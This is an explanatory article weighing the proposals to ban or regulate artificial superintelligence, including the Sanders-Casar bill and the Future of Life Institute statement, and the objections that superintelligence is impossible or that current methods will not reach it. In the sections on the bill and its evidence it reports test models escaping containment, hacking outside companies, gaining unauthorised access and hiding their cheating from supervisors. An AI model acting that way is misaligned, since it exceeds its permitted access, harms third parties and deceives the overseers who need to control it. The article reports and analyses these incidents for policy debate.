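# Arguments against regulating artificial superintelligence and how they fare

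## The proposals and the case for them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as translating a text, writing software or reading an X-ray. The best-known systems today are large models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer tunes these numbers step by step as it processes enormous quantities of text, images and other data. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so a model can surprise even its builders. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

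Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including physics, persuasion and the design of better AI. Most people who expect superintelligence expect AGI first. A system as good as a competent engineer, lawyer and chemist would count as AGI, but a superintelligence would have to be far better than the best engineer, lawyer and chemist alive.

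The word has had a second use since September 2026, when President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He said that "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Common Dreams reported. This use is a new label for AI in general and does not change the technical meaning of superintelligence.

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Scientists, campaigners and a few legislators want governments to ban building one, and others want a halt or official supervision at some stage of development.

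### From reporting duties to bans

The lightest proposals rely on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A reporting duty requires the developer to disclose what it is building, what its safety tests found or what went wrong. An audit duty adds an outside checker. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up its implementation, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A reporting or audit duty alone allows a company to keep building after it discloses an alarming result.

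Licensing removes a developer's freedom to train or release a model without official approval. S. 2938, a bill before the US Senate, comes close to licensing. According to the text on congress.wiki, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with the bill's duties on developers, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Whether approval is required before training or only before release matters a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A rule that applies only at release would have come too late to prevent this.

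A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above a stated level, whether or not the result would be superintelligent. Drafters often set the level as a compute threshold, the number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) used in training. They can also target data center construction. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would stop such construction until Congress enacts protections against the dangers of AI. An earlier draft from his office, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers to a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause.

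Bans are among the most restrictive proposals. A ban can be permanent, or it can be conditional, forbidding superintelligence only until stated conditions are met. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a conditional ban, though its drafters think it could last decades.

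People often argue "against regulation" in general, but an objection can be strong against one proposal and weak against another. If nobody can tell a superintelligence from a very good AGI until after it is running, that is a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence, a much smaller one for a pause at a fixed number of FLOP, and no problem for a duty to report accidents. Similarly, if slower AI means later cures, a pause seems much more harmful than an audit that takes a few weeks.

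### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the best-known call for a conditional prohibition, a one-sentence statement. Its signatories ask for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and five Nobel laureates.

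The two conditions are independent. A company that convinced every specialist that its superintelligence was safe would meet the first but could still fail the second, because the public might not want it. The Statement therefore rests on a claim about consent as well as a claim about danger, and an opponent who rebuts only the claim about danger has not answered the claim about consent. Neither condition comes with a test, since the sentence does not specify which body would declare a consensus or what share of the public would amount to buy-in.

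Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because a conditional prohibition works much like a licensing scheme under which no applicant can yet qualify. Both put the burden of proof on the developer. But under licensing an agency decides on each application, whereas the Statement leaves the decision to scientists at large and the public.

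The institute released a national US poll alongside the Statement. In Hardin's summary, 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% backed robust regulation, and 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the last figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone who doesn't support unregulated development may want light rules and a fast race, or may have no opinion. The 64% figure is the one relevant to the Statement, and it comes from an organisation with a stake in the result.

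### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, turned the demand into a bill, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban, a pause and a licensing scheme, each with a different trigger.

The ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is AGI. The release of 23 September, carried by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, drops "match" and describes an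 AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Even this is a lower bar than the usual definition, which requires outperforming everybody at nearly everything. It doesn't specify which humans, so a system modestly better than a typical professional in most fields might clear it.

An AI also meets the definition if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government", regardless of how it scores on the other criteria. This test addresses the actual fear more directly than any comparison with human ability, but it is harder to apply because an official would have to judge what a system could do before it had done it.

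Citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems whose training uses 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. It would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend more on hiring and rule-writing than on any discovery about safety. A president who disliked the pause could rush out permissive rules to end it sooner, and Congress could prolong it by underfunding the department.

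Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a license, in the form of a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have its makers alter it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

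Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last of these only as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because some existing systems already deceive, and the bill would cover them if the capacity to deceive is enough for a ban. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

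Under the bill, certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution, cancellation of the charter and a permanent end to business.

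The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using measures such as export controls to keep anyone in the world from building superintelligence. The American pause would start immediately, without waiting for China or anyone else to agree. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to this. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that a president could do the same now.

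### Where the bills stand

No government has enacted a ban on superintelligence. The American bill went to committee after its introduction and was still there when Tom's Guide later reported on it. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules. According to Common Dreams, the sponsors told reporters that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats retook the House and Senate in the November 2026 midterms. Even then, Trump, whose position in September was "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," could veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override him.

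People worried about superintelligence disagree about the bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who expects an existential catastrophe if development continues on its present path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, did not endorse it, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier asked Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for an enforceable and verifiable deal.

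In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would also prohibit the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, not a government one. Such bills seldom become law unless ministers support them or find them parliamentary time, so its main effect for now is to put the question before Parliament.

### The case for regulation as a chain

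Supporters of these measures rarely set out their reasoning premise by premise, but it needs roughly five claims:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. They may build it soon.
3. It could be catastrophic.
4. Its developers will not make it safe unless somebody compels them.
5. Rules would lower the risk at a bearable cost.

The first gets the fewest words. Sanders and Casar point to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing, which shows that investors expect AI to become very capable but doesn't show that they are right.

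On the second claim, Hardin reports that leading AI experts think superintelligence is less than ten years away. In the same release, Bengio writes more cautiously that frontier systems could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years, which is closer to AGI. To argue that superintelligence would follow quickly, supporters usually invoke recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Casar singled out recursive self-improvement as a target of the bill. The second claim is also the reason to act now. It matters far more to a proposal that imposes costs immediately, like the pause at 10^25 operations, than to a ban on a machine that may be fifty years off.

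The third claim has two versions, misalignment and malicious use, which Bengio presents together. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. A misaligned superintelligence would be a capable opponent that nobody meant to create, while an aligned one would be a weapon for malicious users. Supporters do not need to think either outcome is likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

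Sanders's office cites the accidents of 2026 here. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and Meta acknowledged that a misconfigured test had let one of its models onto the internet, where it hacked another company. These accidents are good evidence that models can act against their developers' wishes and that containment fails in practice, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The models were well below superintelligence and the harm was of an ordinary kind, so the case for extinction risk also needs an argument that the same failures grow as models become more capable.

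The fourth claim, which the sponsors make in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, is that large developers promised to halt or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. The companies can point to precautions of their own, so the charge depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful". Casar's more general complaint, that voluntary commitments let each company choose how much risk everyone else will bear, is harder to dismiss. He said that this "is not how this works in any other industry."

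Apart from the nuclear comparison, the sponsors say least about the fifth claim. The comparison supports their case in that rivals who distrusted each other did reach a deal, but the support is weaker if software is harder to count than missiles.

A little arithmetic shows how the claims fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the first four all hold, so that without new rules a catastrophe happens. Let *L* be the loss if it does, *r* the fraction of the risk that a given rule removes, and *C* what the rule costs. On a simple expected-value view the rule is worth having when

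*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

A long chain of claims is often weaker than it feels. If four claims are each 80% likely, given the ones before, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8⁴). But 41% would be an alarmingly high value for *p*, and the case for regulation can hold at much lower values. If *p* is 5% and a rule removes a fifth of the risk, the rule is still worth 1% of *L*, which is a great deal if *L* is anything like human extinction. Since the case can survive doubt about a link, an opponent has to show that *p* or *r* is close to zero, show that *C* is enormous, or reject this kind of calculation when the inputs are guesses.

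Researchers have already catalogued the objections, notably Roman Yampolskiy in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), and Bengio in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). Sorted by the link at which they aim, the main ones look like this:

| Claim under attack | Objection |
|---|---|
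| People can build superintelligence | It is impossible |
| They may build it soon | Current methods will not get there |
| It could be catastrophic | It would not be dangerous; the risk is too speculative to act on |
| Developers will not make it safe unaided | Their own safety plans suffice |
| Rules would lower the risk | Nobody could enforce them; rivals would build it anyway |
| The cost would be bearable | Delay costs too much; regulation would itself do harm |

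The objections in the first four rows deny the threat, or at least deny that anyone has shown it, so they bear on *p*. Those in the last two doubt the remedy, and someone who accepts the danger can still make them. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column against the Sanders bill, grants that advanced AI could pose serious threats to freedom and security, but questions whether a federal government that loses billions on the postal service should be in charge of it. Trump's opposition is also mostly of the second kind. He gives one reason about rivals, that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and one about cost, that he will not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

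Doubts about the threat tend to weaken the case for every rule, from the ban to the audit, though a smaller threat is enough to justify a less burdensome rule. Doubts about the remedy have to be assessed separately for each rule, because *r* and *C* depend on the proposal. The value of *r* can also be negative. If a pause in careful countries gave careless ones the lead, it would increase the risk it was meant to reduce, and a larger *p* would make the case for it worse.

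## The argument that superintelligence is impossible

The case for regulating superintelligence starts from the claim that someone could build it. If nobody ever can, the case fails, and there is no chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. But people who call superintelligence impossible mean different things. Some deny that intelligence can grow without limit. Others deny that a computer can do what a mind does. Still others accept that a computer could, but deny that anyone could train such a program in a reasonable time.

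### Intelligence as part of a larger system

In November 2017 François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement so fast that it soon leaves people far behind. Chollet objects that intelligence depends on more than a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language, and most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions. Something else would therefore soon limit a better brain. Scientists already improve their own tools, he says, and scientific progress is still roughly linear.

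Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay passage by passage and answers it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One dispute is over the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Chollet infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies with coin tosses. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row the next toss is still 50-50, and no learner can gain from experience. But suppose the coin has some fixed, unknown bias. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance of heads, after *M* heads and *N* tails, at

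(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about two thirds for heads. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person is more general still, because a person notices when heads and tails alternate, while Laplace's rule uses only the number of each. So some learners are more general than others in a world with patterns, like ours.

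Chollet also argues that if intelligence alone conferred great power, people with exceptional IQs would already be solving the world's major problems. Yudkowsky answers that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them reveal little about what a different kind of brain could do. The limits of the cleverest chimpanzee, for example, did not show that humans could never walk on the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself.

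AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests, because a program can play millions of games of Go quickly, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, although he blames human bureaucracy. So the bottlenecks may well be real, and they are a decent reason to expect a slower rise.

They are not a reason to expect no rise, and Chollet does not claim they are. In the essay, he writes that civilisation as a whole "will create superhuman AI", and denies only that such an AI could then build something greater on its own. He calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. By 2024 he doubted that large language models (LLMs) would ever be truly intelligent but thought systems built with other approaches might be, according to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet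 on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024).

Chollet comes closer to arguing for a limit in a later post, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The post describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder, with less and less to gain. That may be right, but someone would still have to show that humans are already near the bound. Even a machine no better than the best human at learning from experience could run faster and in thousands of copies.

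### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) argues that even AGI is impossible, for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They say that computers can only execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that nobody can model a complex system like the human brain well enough to reproduce what it does. They conclude that no computer will equal human intelligence, however fast it is.

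"Complex" here is a technical term for systems that keep changing their parts and boundaries, draw on outside energy, respond chaotically to small differences and, above all, are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing typically loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning fits a program to past data, so good results in training guarantee good results later only if the later data come from the same distribution, and that human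 behaviour and its surroundings never stay the same in this way.

The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. The paper concedes that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. The impossibility argument then depends on whether models of those systems can be good enough, and for what purpose.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue in part that an intelligent being must cope with complex surroundings, such as weather and markets, and that a machine would need impossibly good models to do so. Simon (2023) replies in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* that people cope with hurricanes using flawed approximations, the best of which are computer models, so either flawed models are enough for coping or humans can't cope either.

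The other part of the case is that nobody can emulate the brain. Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from building another of the same type. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will make landfall, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but wouldn't have to replicate anyone's brain. Simon admits that nobody has yet shown that such a system can be built.

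A popular argument against Landgrebe and Smith is that brains are physical and computers can simulate any physical system, so computers can simulate brains. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the second premise is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. Their reply seems right, but AI companies are not trying to simulate a brain particle by particle.

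Their position has also become less absolute than their titles suggest. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) rested entirely on the argument that AGI would need a mathematical model of human dialogue and that no such model is possible. Chatbots now converse routinely. In 2026 the two describe LLMs as partial models of a complex system, and accept that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. This is a prediction that no such revolution will happen, which is a weaker claim than a proof that it is impossible.

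A machine that only partly emulates the mind need not be inferior to it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare such a machine to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. But a forecasting program predicts tomorrow's weather far better than any unaided person.

### Learning human behaviour as an intractable problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that human cognition is a form of computation, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. On this assumption, a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they claim to prove that nobody can find one by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

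They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. The data are pairs of a situation and something a human might do in it, sampled from a distribution *D*. A string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *Bₛ* is human-like in that situation. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no bigger than her computer's memory allows, such that

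Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time and Ingenia only has to do slightly better. Her method is even allowed to fail on most attempts. The requirement is deliberately weak, because if even this is infeasible, then building a real AGI from such data must be too.

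The proof connects her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of *n*-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, which means roughly that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. (Like most such results, it assumes that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution.)

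Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could use it on the puzzle:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set the limit on program size to *k*.
2. Run the method on samples from the puzzle to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples, repeat the whole procedure many times, and keep the program with the highest score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

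Each step is fast, so her method would quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution. Her method therefore cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a whole human capacity such as language, and that claims that AGI is inevitable are false.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in step 1. Ingenia's task defined *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but step 1 replaces it with whatever distribution the puzzle supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns well from human data may learn nothing from that distribution. The proof is valid if Ingenia's method has to work on every distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, but then it shows only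 that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known for decades.

Guerzhoy shows the error by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks already do so. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

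The proof leaves out the structure of real problems. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that some types of network learn easily. Chollet's use of the no free lunch theorem has the same flaw, since it also applies a result about all conceivable problems to the ones people actually face.

One way to repair the proof might be to find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, such as the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret key. But an AI could fail to predict that output and still be human-like. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the proof can't be repaired, or that an AI could feasibly learn to behave like a person. He leaves the question as open as it was before the theorem.

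### What an impossibility proof would have to exclude

Even a sound version of the Ingenia proof would not rule out superintelligence, because the proof concerns programs that do what a human might do. A system that found a cure no human would have thought of, or attempted a break-in no human would have tried, could fail that test because it was more capable than a human. It could also learn without human examples wherever a computer can check the answer, as AlphaGo Zero did.

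One could object that these feats are narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI because the program beat people at chess and could do nothing else. The objection is fair, and superintelligence by definition requires breadth. But a government has reason to worry well before a system outperforms everyone at everything. A system that exceeded people at scientific research, strategy and hacking would be dangerous even if it were bad at comforting a child.

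To rule out *that* system, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that all three skills draw on the part of the mind that resists modelling. Their case is weakest for hacking. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and most software is a logic system. Models well short of superintelligence have already broken into real companies' systems. Research is a mixed case, since mathematics and chip design are far more orderly than biology. Their case is strongest for strategy, which depends on what other people will do, but even there a machine would only have to be less wrong than its human opponents. Chollet would have to exclude a slow arrival as well as an explosion, and he expects a slow arrival.

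Even a proof that no machine will ever surpass people at everything would not undermine the Sanders bill's clause on AI able to destroy or disempower humanity.

### From "impossible" to "do not regulate"

Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it isn't obvious that governments should reject a ban. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and signed the Statement on Superintelligence, observes that the statement's most vocal opponents don't expect superintelligence in the next few years. If they are right, he argues, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development during those years. The same reasoning applies if superintelligence is impossible, just as a law against building perpetual motion machines would be pointless but wouldn't hinder engineers.

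Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objects to a ban "until proven safe" because he doesn't see "how existing research could really proceed, in practice", as Mowshowitz quotes him. Ball says he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said never to build superintelligence.

This preference makes more sense given that officials would have to act before anyone has built a superintelligence. A patent office can wait for a perpetual motion machine to arrive and then test it, but nobody wants to wait for a finished superintelligence, so an effective ban has to stop projects that *might* produce one. Mowshowitz accepts this, since he reads the Statement as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. But officials would have to estimate that chance, and if they wrongly believe superintelligence is possible,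 they will block projects that would only have produced very good ordinary AI. The harm done by the ban therefore depends on what officials believe, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

Max Tegmark, whose institute published the Statement, replied to Ball that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement. He has a point, since an inspector can see a child working in a factory but can't tell partway through a training run what the finished model will be able to do.

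The two are right about different rules. Mowshowitz is right about rules that apply only to superintelligence, such as a penalty for building one, because nobody could incur the penalty if superintelligence is impossible. This holds only if superintelligence is defined strictly. The Sanders bill sets a lower threshold, which could cover systems that none of the impossibility arguments rule out.

Ball is right about rules that use a stand-in for superintelligence. The bill's pause at 10²⁵ operations would bind companies from the first day, whether or not superintelligence is possible, and so would its ban on "precursor characteristics" if officials read it broadly. A conditional prohibition enforced in this way would also be hard to lift if superintelligence is impossible, because scientists could hardly agree that a project will build it safely, and agreement that it is impossible is not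 one of the Statement's conditions for lifting the ban.

Duties to report accidents or submit to audits, by contrast, cost the same whether or not superintelligence is possible, and supporters can defend them by pointing to what existing models have done.

If someone is only 90% sure that superintelligence is impossible, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be a tenth of what it would be if they knew superintelligence was possible. That still leaves a risk to weigh against the drawbacks of each rule.

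## The argument that current methods will not get there

Someone can accept that superintelligence is possible and still think it is too far off to need a law. This objection attacks the claim that people may build superintelligence soon, and it has four steps:

1. The leading AI systems are large language models, and scaling them up will not produce even human-level intelligence.
2. Human-level intelligence needs something else, which nobody has invented yet.
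3. So superintelligence is not close.
4. So governments can wait.

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of language models, argue for the first two steps. The last two need separate support, because someone could come up with a missing invention next year.

### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025. He told the Financial Times that language models are useful but a dead end for superintelligence because they lack an understanding of the physical world, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026). He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal simulation of its surroundings that lets it predict what an action would lead to before it acts. He also objects that a language model works within a fixed window of text, learns nothing lasting from its conversations,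 and predicts likely words without determining whether they are true, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

LeCun supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word). At three bytes each, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

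16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

by sight alone. LeCun infers that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who looks at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns very little, and children born blind still grow up intelligent. The calculation also covers only text, but developers already train frontier models on images and, through trial and error, on tasks that a computer can score.

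LeCun's other favourite example fits badly with this one. When Elon Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Billions of hours is vastly more than any child has seen, so if cars still can't drive everywhere, the problem is how machines learn, not how much data they have. This is probably the better version of LeCun's case.

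Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that current methods are weak at reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that language models solved small stacks but broke down on larger ones. The same simple procedure works for a stack of any size, so this suggests that the models hadn't learned it. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a later experiment at Tufts University with models that control robots. On a three-block version of the puzzle, the best such model succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program succeeded 95% of the time. The hybrid also solved 78% of four-block puzzles, which were new to it, while the other models solved none, and it used nearly a hundred times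 less energy. Marcus concludes that AI needs hybrids of this "neurosymbolic" kind.

The experiments are decent evidence that a neural network on its own generalises badly in some cases. They are weaker evidence about the products companies could soon sell, because a language model that can't list the moves for a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle can still write a ten-line program that solves it.

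Many researchers share these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the society's panel of 24 researchers listed gaps much like those LeCun describes, including long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning.

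The question behind the 76% gave no date, so the figure is not a forecast, though people often cite it as one. A respondent who expected one new idea in 2027 and AGI in 2028 should have answered "very unlikely". According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part, 67% of them mainly from academia and 19% from corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. In its chapter on robots and other embodied systems, the area where LeCun expects the most trouble, the panel writes that there "seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to reaching human-level performance or better.

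### Diminishing returns to scale

The scaling argument can be made with numbers. Developers measure a language model's error by how badly it predicts the next word of a text it has not seen. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this error falls as a small power of the compute used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

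To halve the error, a developer has to multiply the compute by a factor *k* for which *k*^(−0.05) = ½. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000.

So halving the error takes about a million times the compute. If the first training run cost $100 million, the second would cost about $100 trillion at the same prices, roughly the world's annual economic output. Electricity would run out sooner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Even a thousand data centres of that size, far short of a million, would draw around twice as much power as the United States uses on average. Better chips and longer training runs ease the problem but don't remove it. Text is also scarce if LeCun is right that the largest models have already used nearly all of it.

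But a small drop in prediction error can come with a large gain in capability. Much of the error is unavoidable, because no reader could know whether an author will write "big" or "large" next. A model that learns to follow a proof gets better at predicting only the few words that depend on the proof, so its average error hardly changes even though it can do much more.

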